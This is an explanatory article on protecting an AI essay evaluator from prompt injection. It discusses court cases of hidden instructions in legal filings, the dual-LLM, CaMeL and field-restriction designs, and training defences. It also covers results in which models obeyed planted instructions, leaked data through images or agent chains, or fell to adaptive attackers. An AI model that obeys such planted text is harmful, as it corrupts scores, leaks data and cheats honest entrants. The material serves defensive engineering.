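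Failing open makes sense where an interruption would do more harm than an attack, as it might for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. It's a poor choice for an evaluator, because the sender can cause the failure. An entrant could submit a file so long or badly formed that the reviewer times out. A system that fails open would then pass the file straight to the evaluator, whereas one that fails closed would only hold up the attacker's own entry.

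Failing closed delays honest entrants. If 1% of reviews fail, a prize with 10,000 entries holds 100 essays through no fault of the entrants. If the failures are random, a retry clears most of them, since the same failure rate would leave about one. During an outage retries fail too, and the essays have to wait until the service returns. The program should give entries held by a failed review a different reason code from flagged ones, so that an entrant whose review timed out does not receive a notice about suspicious text.

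### Reject, hold or remove

When a submission is flagged, the system can automatically reject it, hold it for human review, or remove the suspect part and process the rest.

Rejection suits submissions that are easy to redo. A player whose game move is flagged can type another. For the prize, automatic rejection would exclude 198 honest entrants, many of whom could not write a new essay before the deadline. Holding an entry avoids this but takes staff time.

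Removing a hidden instruction lets the submission proceed, and a 2026 Brazilian labour court case shows why that can matter. Two lawyers filed a worker's claim in Parauapebas, Pará, with a hidden instruction to any AI system that read it. Brazil's labour courts use an AI tool called Galileu to process filings. According to an account from the court that developed the tool, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage, alerted the judge with the technical details and kept the passage from being processed. It made no recommendation about the lawyers, and the judge examined the text himself before acting.

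He ruled on 12 May 2026. The fine was 10% of the amount in dispute, which Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, puts at roughly R$84,000, or about US$16,000. The court still decided the worker's claim and upheld part of it, according to OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso state bar association. If Galileu had rejected the filing, the worker would have suffered for something the lawyers did.

Mondaq's article says that the screening kept the document from reaching the model, but the court's account says only that Galileu blocked the inserted content. Detecting one such passage also does not show how many others Galileu misses.

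The instruction may have been meant for the other side's lawyers rather than the court, since it asked for a superficial response to the petition and responding is their job. Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* quotes the court's finding that the instruction targeted any AI system used by the opposing party or the court. Galileu could protect only the court, so an employer's lawyer who pasted the petition into a chatbot would have needed a separate screen.

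Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, responded with national guidance on 9 June. The decision approving it, CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), reports that the Superior Court of Justice had found petitions with hidden instructions in its files within days of the Parauapebas case.

CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) recommends separating suspect text from the visible text before anything reaches the model. The system should keep the suspect passage, record which filing and page it came from and the technical reason for removing it, and let a person review it. Silently deleting the passage would destroy possible evidence. CNJ wants this done when the document enters the system, because a summary shaped by a hidden instruction can still look impartial when the output is checked.

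Removing flagged text protects the evaluator only from what the detector finds. An entrant could plant one obvious instruction and one subtle one, and a program that cut only the obvious one would pass the other to the evaluator. Removing visible text also changes the essay, and might cut a quotation that the argument depends on. The prize should therefore hold any essay that contains text addressed to the marker.

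### Keeping flagged text out of later prompts

Once the program has flagged a text, it should keep that text out of every later prompt, not only the evaluator's. For example, the organisers might ask a second model to write a polite letter explaining why they held an essay, and include the essay so that the letter can be specific. Any instruction planted in the essay would then reach a model whose output goes to entrants.

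The same thing can happen when a model summarises the week's logs for staff. In OpenAI's sample code, the reviewing model returns a written explanation with its yes or no, and the guardrail passes both on. The sample filter in inDepth.dev's tutorial copies the matched phrase into its reason for blocking. Staff may find the explanation or the phrase helpful, but either can put the attacker's words in a log.

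Conversations carry a further risk because programs usually send the whole history to the model with each new message. If the program refuses a flagged message but leaves it in the history, the model will read it on the next turn. Staff can also break the rule by pasting a strange passage into a chatbot and asking what it means.

The program can enforce most of this through access rights. It stores flagged text where the prompt-building code has no permission to read it. The rest of the system receives only an entry number, a page number and a reason code from a fixed list, such as "4127, page 3, hidden text". A model can safely summarise these records because the attacker wrote none of the words in them. The notice to the entrant should likewise come from a template.

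Once a person clears a flagged essay, it can go to the evaluator like any other. If staff removed something from the essay first, the program should review the new version from the beginning.

### What to tell the sender

A notice that reads "we could not process your entry" gives an attacker very little useful information. It is equally unhelpful to an honest entrant whose conversion software left white text in the file and who would gladly fix the problem if someone explained it.

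The risk of explaining a flag depends on its type. A notice about hidden text on page 3 helps an honest entrant find it and gives little new information to someone who put it there deliberately. But an attacker who can see a classifier's score can change one phrase at a time and keep whatever lowers the score. The notice should therefore give the kind of problem and the page, and leave out the score, the threshold and the exact rule. The organisers can still name the rule to someone who appeals, if it has no bearing on other entries.

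Even a bare refusal gives attackers some information if they can resubmit without limit. If each new version had an independent 10% chance of passing the reviewer, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one passing. Honest entrants rarely need more than one corrected version, so the prize organisers can limit each entrant to one resubmission.

The wording should also not accuse the writer, since more than two-thirds of the flagged essays are honest. Suspicion alone can harm the person suspected. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the bar association in the Brazilian state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer while investigating suspected prompt injection. It acted after a public court decision described hidden commands in a petition, but before it formally received the court's notice.

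A Connecticut court handled a similar discovery more patiently, in the case of the self-represented man whose filings had too much white space. The court does not use AI to review filings, and the hidden instruction had no effect on any ruling. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, reports that the court issued an order stating what it had found and gave the man a hearing before deciding whether he had done anything wrong. He hid more text in his next filing, and again on the morning of the hearing. He said the first instruction was an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke.

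Judge Walter Spader did not believe him. In his decision of 6 August 2026, he wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt", so the instruction's failure made no difference. He withdrew the man's right to file electronically and required him to bring paper copies to the clerk's office, but did not fine him and let the lawsuit continue. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes him calling this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct".

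The man kept using white text after the court's precise notice, so the notice neither stopped him nor helped him evade detection. The sanction also fits the offence well because a printout has no hidden text layer, although a visible instruction would survive if someone scanned the page. The prize could do something similar by asking a flagged entrant to paste the essay into a plain text box, which discards fonts and colours. The program would still have to check for invisible characters.

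If the program rejects flagged essays automatically, an appeal is the first time a person looks at the case. If it holds them for a person to review, a different person should hear the appeal. Either way, the person deciding the appeal needs the suspect passage, an image of the page and the reason for the flag. The entrant's appeal letter is new text from the same sender, so it needs its own review before any model reads it.

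### The cost of human review

At five minutes each, the 288 held essays take 24 hours to review, or about three working days for one person. The review time depends heavily on the threshold at which the language model in the cascade confirms a flag. In the table below, the second row is the cascade from earlier. The last row has no language model, so staff read everything that the rules and classifier flag. The other two rows are illustrative.

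| Threshold | Manipulated essays held | Honest essays held | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75 | 50 | 10.4 hours |
| As before | 90 | 198 | 24 hours |
| Low | 94 | 495 | 49.1 hours |
| No language model | 95 | 990 | 90.4 hours |

Each further step takes more work per additional manipulated essay caught. Moving from the high threshold to the one used before catches 15 more and takes 13.6 more hours, a little under an hour each. The low threshold catches another four and takes another 25 hours, over six hours each. Doing without the language model catches one more and takes another 41 hours. The organisers have to decide how much work it is worth doing to keep one manipulated essay away from the evaluator, given that the later stages limit the harm it can do.

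Most of the cost comes from reading honest essays, so it falls only slightly when attacks are rare. If planted instructions were as rare as in the Duke study, staff would still spend 17 hours on held essays to find about six planted instructions, or nearly three hours for each one found.

Automatic rejection saves only part of this staff time, because some entrants will appeal. If half of the 198 honest entrants appealed, staff would spend just over eight hours on their cases. The other 99 would lose their place without anyone reading their essays.

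A better way to save time is to make each check shorter. If staff see the suspect passage beside an image of the page, many cases of hidden text may take one minute instead of five. At one minute each, the 288 essays would take less than five hours. CNJ also warns that human supervision can become a mere formality when the volume is high and reviewers lack logs, sources and marked passages. In the essay prize, a tired reviewer who has just cleared several honest essays could easily clear the next one without reading it.

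## Isolating the model that evaluates

The cascade passes 9,712 essays to the evaluator, and ten of them contain a planted instruction. The organisers can limit the harm from those ten by restricting what the evaluator can do, which has very little downside. They can also restrict what it reads, by having another model turn each essay into observations and showing the evaluator only those. This makes the evaluation less accurate, and it suits some tasks much better than others.

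### Restricting what the evaluator can do

A tool is a function that a model can call through the surrounding program, such as one that sends an e-mail or searches a database. An evaluator needs no tools, so the programmer can leave its list of tools empty. A planted instruction to send an e-mail then produces only useless text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

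The evaluator should have no network access either, including indirect access through the text it writes. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, points out that a model's text can leak data even when the model has no tools. If a program displays an image whose web address contains private information, loading the image sends that information to whoever runs the server. A link does the same when someone clicks on it. The prize's program should therefore strip links and images from written feedback before anyone opens it.

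An evaluator with no memory between submissions starts each essay from the same prompt. If it does keep memory, an instruction planted in one essay could still be in the prompt for the next thousand. Programmers can add memory by accident, for example by reusing one chat session for many essays or by letting the model keep notes on its marking so far.

The prompt should also contain no secrets, such as passwords, other entrants' names or the jury's private comments. The rubric has to be in the prompt, so the organisers should assume that entrants may learn its contents.

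Finally, each call to the evaluator should contain only one submission. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a résumé screener that pastes every résumé into a single prompt. An applicant can then plant an instruction in their own résumé to promote themselves and discredit the others. Even without an attack, such a screener may struggle with more than a few dozen résumés.

An evaluator that reads one submission per call can't compare submissions directly, a method some operators prefer to absolute scoring. To pick the better of two essays, it has to read both in one prompt, so an instruction in either can affect how it judges the other. The prize's organisers can avoid this by having every essay scored separately and comparing the scores in code. If they want direct comparisons among the last 20 essays, people can make them.

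### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison's problem was harder than essay marking. He wanted an assistant that could read his e-mail and act on his requests without obeying instructions in the e-mails. In his design, a privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, written in ordinary code, passes data between them.

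Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest e-mail and store it under the name $VAR1.
3. The controller does so and tells the privileged model only that the e-mail is there.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
5. The controller puts the text of the e-mail into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2.
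6. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.
7. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays it.

The privileged model has received only two names, not the text they refer to, so an instruction in the e-mail cannot make it delete the user's mailbox, although it can still distort the summary.

To stay protected, the privileged model must never receive the quarantined model's text. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of those categories and then pass it to the privileged model.

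He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker who manipulates a summary can also persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

The essay prize avoids much of this difficulty. The evaluator corresponds to the quarantined model and the organisers' program to the controller. The prize needs no privileged model, because every essay goes through the same steps, which a programmer can write down in advance. It would need one only if staff wanted an assistant for open-ended requests, such as finding the ten best essays on rivers and inviting their writers to a reading.

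### CaMeL: a program and a record of where data came from

In the dual-LLM pattern, an attacker can still corrupt the data an action uses without changing the sequence of actions, a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document there without seeing the address, which it handles only as the variable $VAR1.

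DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes the gap in three steps. Before anything reads the notes, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter then runs the program and records, for every value, which other values it came from and who may see it. It checks this record against a security policy before each tool call. A policy might let the program send documents to known addresses but require the user's approval for any other address.

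Willison welcomed CaMeL because its guarantees come from ordinary security engineering rather than from another model that detects most attacks. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve one action after another start approving everything.

In later tests by other researchers, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but the amount of useful work it prevented varied. Most of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. In one comparison in *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL cut successful attacks from 28.3% to 0.4%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 87.0% to 40.4%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

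CaMeL seems to reduce task success less with better models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran it without security policies on five models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason for the loss is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

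They also adapted AgentDojo to systems in which several agents work together. CaMeL reduced successful attacks there from 12.9% to 0.2%. The average hides large differences, since 36.1% of attacks worked on an unprotected GPT-4.1 and none on an unprotected GPT-5.5. (Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attackers who adapt.)

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way, which the researchers demonstrated with a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, a second sent messages and a third coordinated them. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the agent that read it or the coordinator. But the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats requests from the coordinator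 as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to the colleague and also e-mailed it to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each request two parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any request that has text from a tool in the instruction part. With this change no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points. The essay prize's organisers could make the same mistake by sending the evaluator's written feedback to a second model to improve the style. The text would arrive as part of a request from the organisers' own software.

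CaMeL itself would do little to protect an essay prize judged by an LLM. It protects the choice of actions and restricts where data can go, but an entrant who plants an instruction in an essay wants to change the score. The interpreter would correctly record that the score came from the essay, but that record wouldn't reveal the manipulation, because honest scores come from the essay too.

### Design patterns that suit an evaluator

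Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build a system around a model that may obey planted instructions. Most protect agents that act on a user's behalf, so only some help with evaluation.

| Pattern | How it works | Use in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Only where the submission is itself a choice, such as a move in a game |
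| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | None, because an evaluator calls no tools |
| Map-reduce | A separate call handles each document, and a later step combines the restricted results | The basic form of the pipeline |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Assistants and reports for staff |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | None, because programmers know the steps in advance |
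| Context-minimisation | The program removes the user's text before a model writes the reply | Feedback and conversations |

Plan-then-execute would be a particularly misleading choice because it guarantees that the evaluator performs only the planned step, "score this essay", but does not protect the score itself.

Map-reduce is named after a method of spreading a large computation over many machines. In the map step, an isolated model reads one résumé and returns scores or facts in a fixed format, such as years of experience. In the reduce step, the program combines the results and lists the best candidates. If ordinary code performs the reduce step, that step has no model for an instruction hidden in a résumé to influence. If a model performs it, the program must ensure that the map results contain no free text.

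Recruiters may also want a few sentences on why one candidate came first. For this, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model that has read only the job advertisement and the recruiter's request writes a template with gaps, such as "X has Y more years of experience than the others". Code fills the gaps with values that quarantined models extracted from the résumés. The completed sentence is safe to show to another model as long as the values are numbers. It may still be false, because an instruction in the résumé can make the quarantined model report 20 years instead of two.

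### How much a field can carry

A field with k permitted values carries at most log₂ k bits of information. A yes or no carries one bit, and a score from 1 to 5 carries 2.3. The prize's four scores have 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations, or 9.3 bits. By contrast, 1,000 characters of feedback can carry about 4,750 bits, even if the writer uses only the 26 letters and the space.

The evaluator should have no secrets, even when it outputs only scores, because the scores can leak them. If entrants see their scores and can resubmit as often as they like, an attacker could in theory extract a 128-bit password in 14 submissions. With one resubmission per entrant, an attacker could extract fewer than 19 bits.

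How much information a value can carry matters less than what the receiving component does with it. A score of 4 is safe to put in another model's prompt because a bare number contains no instruction, while a sentence of feedback might. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) bases its defence on this difference. Its quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote.

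They also limit the length of any list of values, because a long series of numbers could encode text. A single whole number with no limit could do the same, so "a whole number from 1 to 5" is a better rule than "a whole number".

Short text fields are a compromise that protects less reliably against instructions than passing on only a number. For a programming assistant that reads other people's documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only a formal description of the functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. They think an instruction is unlikely to survive this.

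### Restricting what the evaluator reads

If fixed fields can protect the model after the evaluator, they can also protect the evaluator. A reader model fills in the fields from the raw submission, and the evaluator judges the submission from those fields.

The online shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built comes close to this. Product reviews can contain planted instructions, so a quarantined model reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent sees the median of each score across the reviews and decides whether to buy. The researchers compared this agent and two others with unprotected versions.

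| Task | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Arranging meetings | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The protection did not reduce performance when the useful information fitted into the fields, such as a suggested meeting time, which is always one of a limited number of slots. But a bug report explains in ordinary language what went wrong, and the reader model lost much of that explanation when it reduced the report to a category and a list of places in the code.

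An essay, like a bug report, is harder to reduce to a few fields than a meeting time is. The reader model could record whether the essay states a thesis, how many sources it cites and whether it answers the main objection fully, partly or not at all. Two essays with the same record would then get the same score, even if one was well written and the other was barely coherent. More fields would help, but *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that the quarantined model in all such designs has to compress everything it has seen. Jacob and colleagues did not test marking, so it is unknown how much accuracy an essay prize would lose.

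A summary in the reader model's own words would preserve more of the essay than the fields do. But it could also repeat or rephrase an instruction from the essay, passing to the evaluator what the fields had kept out.

Even with fixed fields, a planted instruction can mislead the reader model. An instruction that could have made the evaluator award full marks can probably make the reader model falsely report a clear thesis, 20 sources and a complete answer to the objection. The evaluator would then reason sensibly from a false description of the essay. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception.

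Their zero for the shopping agent is also weak evidence on this point. The planted instruction was meant to drive the agent away from the product page, not to make the quarantined model return particular numbers, and it appeared in only one of several reviews. A median limits the effect of a single false value. If five reviews have support scores of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, changing the 6 to a 10 leaves the median at 4. An essay has a single author, so there are no other reviews to offset a false score.

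Restricted reading works best when code or staff can check the reader model's observations. Code can count words and confirm that a cited work appears in the bibliography. For anything that needs judgement, the reader model can give a paragraph number so that staff can look up the passage. The reader model should not copy the passage into the evaluator's prompt, because the evaluator would then be reading the entrant's words.

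If all the observations are numbers and categories, ordinary code can often turn them into a score, so the second model may not be needed. The arrangement makes most sense for submissions that consist mainly of facts, such as job applications, or where the second model has powers that need protecting. An evaluator that reads the essays would suit the essay prize better.

### Keeping the evaluator away from users

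The feedback field is by far the least restricted part of the output contract. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator writes the feedback and the program sends it only to the entrant concerned. An entrant who planted an instruction then receives the text it produced. The main risk is embarrassment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention "screenshot attacks", in which someone makes a company's chatbot produce something ridiculous and publishes the result.

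The evaluator can instead choose comments from a list that the organisers wrote. With 60 comments and three choices per essay, the field carries less than 18 bits, and no entrant can insert text that the organisers did not write. However, many entrants will receive identical comments.

A second model could make these letters less mechanical, provided it receives only the scores and the chosen comments. This restriction is called context-minimisation, and a medical chatbot shows how strictly the program has to apply it. The chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, gets an answer from a doctor or a database, and explains it to the patient. If the program removes the patient's message before the explanation but leaves the summary in the prompt, an instruction in the message can still get through in the summary. Removing the summary too solves that problem, but the explanation can then no longer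 respond to anything the patient said. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest a summary with fixed fields and no free text, which keeps most of the benefit if the symptoms fit the fields.

In conversations, the model that talks to the user should be separate from the model that evaluates the user. An automated interviewer has to remember earlier answers and respond to what the applicant says, which gives the applicant many chances to influence it. It should therefore have no access to scores and no role in setting them. After the interview, the program sends the transcript to an isolated evaluator in a single call.

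Half of the transcript comes from the interviewer model, and an applicant might get that model to call an answer outstanding. The evaluator would then see the praise in the interviewer's part of the record. Willison's advice for chains of models is to treat a model's output as untrusted once that model has read untrusted text. If the interviewer asks its questions from a fixed list, the program can give the evaluator only the original questions and the applicant's answers. If the interviewer improvises its questions, the program can't do this, and the evaluator's prompt should at least say that the interviewer's remarks are not evidence.

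### The evaluator's own resistance

Isolation limits the damage a planted instruction can do, but it does not make the evaluator's judgement sound. The evaluator still has to read the submission or someone's account of it, and either can be misleading. In the essay prize, ten entrants could still receive scores they did not earn even if all the restrictions described so far worked perfectly.

In their résumé and product review cases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that a planted instruction can still improve the result for the document that contains it. They argue that an attacker could have achieved the same by sending an especially good-looking résumé or writing a good review. That is reasonable for a shopping site that only wants to stop one review from affecting other products. The argument is much weaker for a prize, which has to distinguish a good essay from a bad one that contains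 an instruction. A manipulated essay can also take an honest entrant's place, even though its instruction cannot change that entrant's score. If the prize has 20 winners and five manipulated essays get full marks, up to five honest entrants lose their prizes.

How many of the ten succeed depends on the evaluator. Marking off the submission in the prompt helps little. In the comparison in *Kairos*, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time with delimiters around the untrusted data and 28.3% without them. Repeating the user's request after the data lowered the rate to 14.4%, but neither measure protected an evaluator in the RobustJudge tests. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) reports that attackers nearly always succeeded in one AgentDojo set-up, whether or not the system marked untrusted text.

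Training has achieved more, but the results depend on the attacker. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The best earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, trains the model on pairs of answers to a text with a planted instruction, teaching it to prefer the answer that ignores the instruction. This cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it ten tries per example. It succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 97.9% against the undefended model.

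Peng and colleagues think such methods fail because they grade each answer as a whole. A model often does its task and also follows the planted instruction, and a single grade cannot separate the two parts. Their method grades every token. The model in training answers a text that contains a planted instruction. A frozen copy of the original model, given the same text without the instruction, then estimates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training encourages the tokens to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the model did and discourages those to which it assigns a lower one, including the tokens that follow the instruction.

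With this training, the attacking model succeeded 9.0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until somebody built a better attacker. The tests covered general tasks, not marking. Operators can also use the method only on models they can train.

A trained model may also resist instructions by skipping the sentences that contain them, which is a problem for an evaluator that is supposed to read everything. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to detect this. In one task, the model has to list every university in a text that includes an inserted question asking which state a particular university is in. A model that obeys the insertion names the state, one that treats it as part of the text adds that university to its list, and one that skips it does neither.

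Hermon and colleagues define a model's security as the share of insertions it does not obey, and its fidelity as the share it does not skip. None of the 48 configurations they tested scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B had 47.8% security and 96.5% fidelity without a defence, and 99.3% security and 71.0% fidelity with SecAlign, a method closely related to Meta-SecAlign. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity. Letting models reason at length before answering raised security by 12.6 points on average and lowered fidelity by less than one point, so it is probably worth trying first.

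Which model is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose 5% of the 9,702 honest essays contain a sentence that looks like an instruction, such as an appeal to the reader or a quoted order. That is 485 essays. At the rates for Llama 3.3 70B, the undefended model would obey about five of the ten planted instructions and skip a sentence in 17 honest essays. The defended model would probably obey none, and would skip a sentence in about 141. (The real figure may well be lower, since the benchmark's insertions include some written to look like attacks.)

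With the defended model, the organisers would protect up to five prizes but judge another 124 honest essays with a sentence missing. One sentence makes no difference to the score of most essays, so the defended model looks like the better choice. It might not be in a competition for speeches, where direct appeals to the audience are part of the craft.

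## Computing the result in ordinary code

The referee turns the evaluator's findings into a mark, using weights and limits that the organisers set before the contest.

Code can also do part of the evaluation. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) describes a system that assesses programs written by AI models for PETSc, a library for scientific computing. Its last stage has eight evaluators. Two use only deterministic checks, and six rely on a language model for questions such as whether the code is readable. The designers use code wherever it can verify a property directly. The system's final report shows the score for each category beside the total, so a reader can tell whether a low mark came from a failed check or from a language model's assessment.

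Essays leave less for code to verify. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonian exams, found that models agreed with human markers well enough to help with important exams. It still recommends against making a model the only grader. Suppose the essay prize awards up to 100 points, of which 40 come from checks that need no model:

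| Check | Points |
|---|---|
| The essay has between 1,500 and 2,500 words | 10 |
| The bibliography lists at least five works | 10 |
| The text cites every work in the bibliography | 10 |
| Every quotation from the set book matches the book | 10 |

The other 60 points come from ten yes-or-no findings by the evaluator, worth six points each. These findings replace the four marks from 1 to 5.

### Ten findings instead of a score

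A mark of 4 for "argument" gives the referee almost nothing to check, because any whole number from 1 to 5 satisfies the contract. With a narrower question, such as whether the essay answers an objection, the evaluator can point to the passage that supports its answer. The organisers might ask whether the essay:

1. answers the set question
2. states its main claim in the first two paragraphs
3. gives a reason for that claim
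4. gives a second, independent reason
5. supports a reason with evidence from a source
6. presents a serious objection
7. answers that objection
8. defines a term on which the argument depends
9. admits a limit of its own argument
10. draws a conclusion that goes beyond its opening claim

For each criterion, the evaluator returns four fields in this order:

| Field | Type | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
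| criterion | whole number | 1 to 10, each exactly once |
| reason | text | up to 300 characters |
| quote | text | 8 to 40 consecutive words from the essay, or empty if the answer is no |
| met | true or false | true, false |

The evaluator doesn't have to support a "no" with a quotation, because an essay without an objection has no passage to quote. The referee can therefore use the quotation check to catch an undeserved "yes", but it cannot detect an undeserved "no". If the evaluator overlooks an objection, the entrant loses six points.

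The reason and the quotation can contain the entrant's own words, so the program should store them for staff only.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a similar system called RULERS. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, and the program then freezes the list so that every essay faces the same questions. The evaluator answers each item with 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and copies supporting passages from the essay. Code checks the passages and computes a score for each group of items:

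μ = sum of the answers / (2 × number of items)

If the answers to five items are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, then μ is 6/10. On a scale from 1 to 5, that corresponds to 3.4, which the code rounds to 3.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human markers on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. On 7,421 student essays, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.71 with RULERS and 0.46 when it gave one overall score. Part of the gain came from RULERS' final step, which adjusts the scores to fit 200 essays marked by people. The same adjustment raised the single-score method to 0.54, so the rest of RULERS accounts for the remaining 0.17.

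The quotations contributed little to agreement. Without them and their check, it fell from 0.71 to 0.68, a difference within the margin of error. The stronger argument for quotations is that they make some false findings detectable, though Hong and colleagues did not test this with hostile essays. The method used more than three times as many tokens per essay as asking for one score.

Narrow questions do not guarantee correct answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many frontier models on single rubric items for research reports and programming tasks, and found that they still made substantial errors. Checking several items in one call was cheaper but less accurate. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers improved accuracy, though each extra vote added less. For the prize, using a separate call for every criterion would increase the number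 of calls from 9,712 to 97,120.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested a design in which one call collects quotations and a second call judges from them alone. The study covered 24,000 judgments in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose between answers. Compared with a single structured call, the two-call design lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points and made the models 8 to 10 points more likely to change their choice when the answers appeared in a different order. Asking for evidence and a verdict in one reply worked about as well as ordinary judging. This is a further reason to let the prize's evaluator read the whole essay and to use the quotations only as a check.

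### The referee step by step

The referee receives the evaluator's reply, the text that the evaluator read, and the points from the checks without a model:

```
def referee(reply, essay, code_points):
    try:
        findings = parse(reply)
        check_contract(findings)

        points = 0
        for f in findings:
            if f.met and occurs(f.quote, essay):
                points = points + 6

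        total = code_points + points
        if works_cited(essay) < 2:
            total = min(total, 50)

        if total < 0 or total > 100:
            return NO_RESULT
        return total
    except AnyError:
        return NO_RESULT
```

The program first parses the reply as structured data. It then checks that there are exactly ten findings, that each criterion appears once, and that every field has the right type and length. It also rejects fields not in the contract, such as "total" or "winner". Any of these errors ends the calculation.

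Next, the referee searches the essay for each quotation and counts a yes only if its quotation appears there. If a quotation is invented, the referee withholds the six points and continues the calculation, because the reply is still readable. Several invented quotations in one essay are a good reason for a person to look at it.

The referee then adds up the points and applies a cap, which limits an essay that cites fewer than two works to at most 50 points. The last range check should never fail if the rest of the program is correct, but it is easy to include and would catch a programming mistake.

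"No result" is different from a score of zero. The program can run the evaluator once more, and if the second reply is also faulty, a person has to mark the essay. A zero would punish an honest entrant for a technical fault, while an average score would reward an entrant whose below-average essay made the evaluator produce an unreadable reply.

Some programs clamp out-of-range numbers, moving them to the nearest permitted value. If the evaluator reported the total itself, clamping would turn a score of 999 on a 100-point scale into 100, giving the entrant full marks. Returning no result is better, because a score of 999 is clear evidence of a fault. Neither method stops an undeserved 100, which is within the permitted range.

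### What a captured evaluator can change

Suppose an entrant plants an instruction that gives them complete control over the evaluator's reply. Their essay has earned all 40 points from the checks that don't use a model, and it deserves three of the ten possible yeses.

| Evaluator | Yeses counted | Points from findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 18 | 58 |
| Captured, no quotation check | 10 | 60 | 100 |
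| Captured, check rejects 4 false yeses | 6 | 36 | 76 |

The captured evaluator turns three yeses into ten and adds 42 points. If the quotation check rejects four of the seven false yeses, the gain is 18. In general, the gain is

6 × (10 − d − r)

where d is the number of deserved yeses and r is the number of false ones that the referee rejects. The four in this example are an assumption, and an attacker who knows about the check would try to make r zero.

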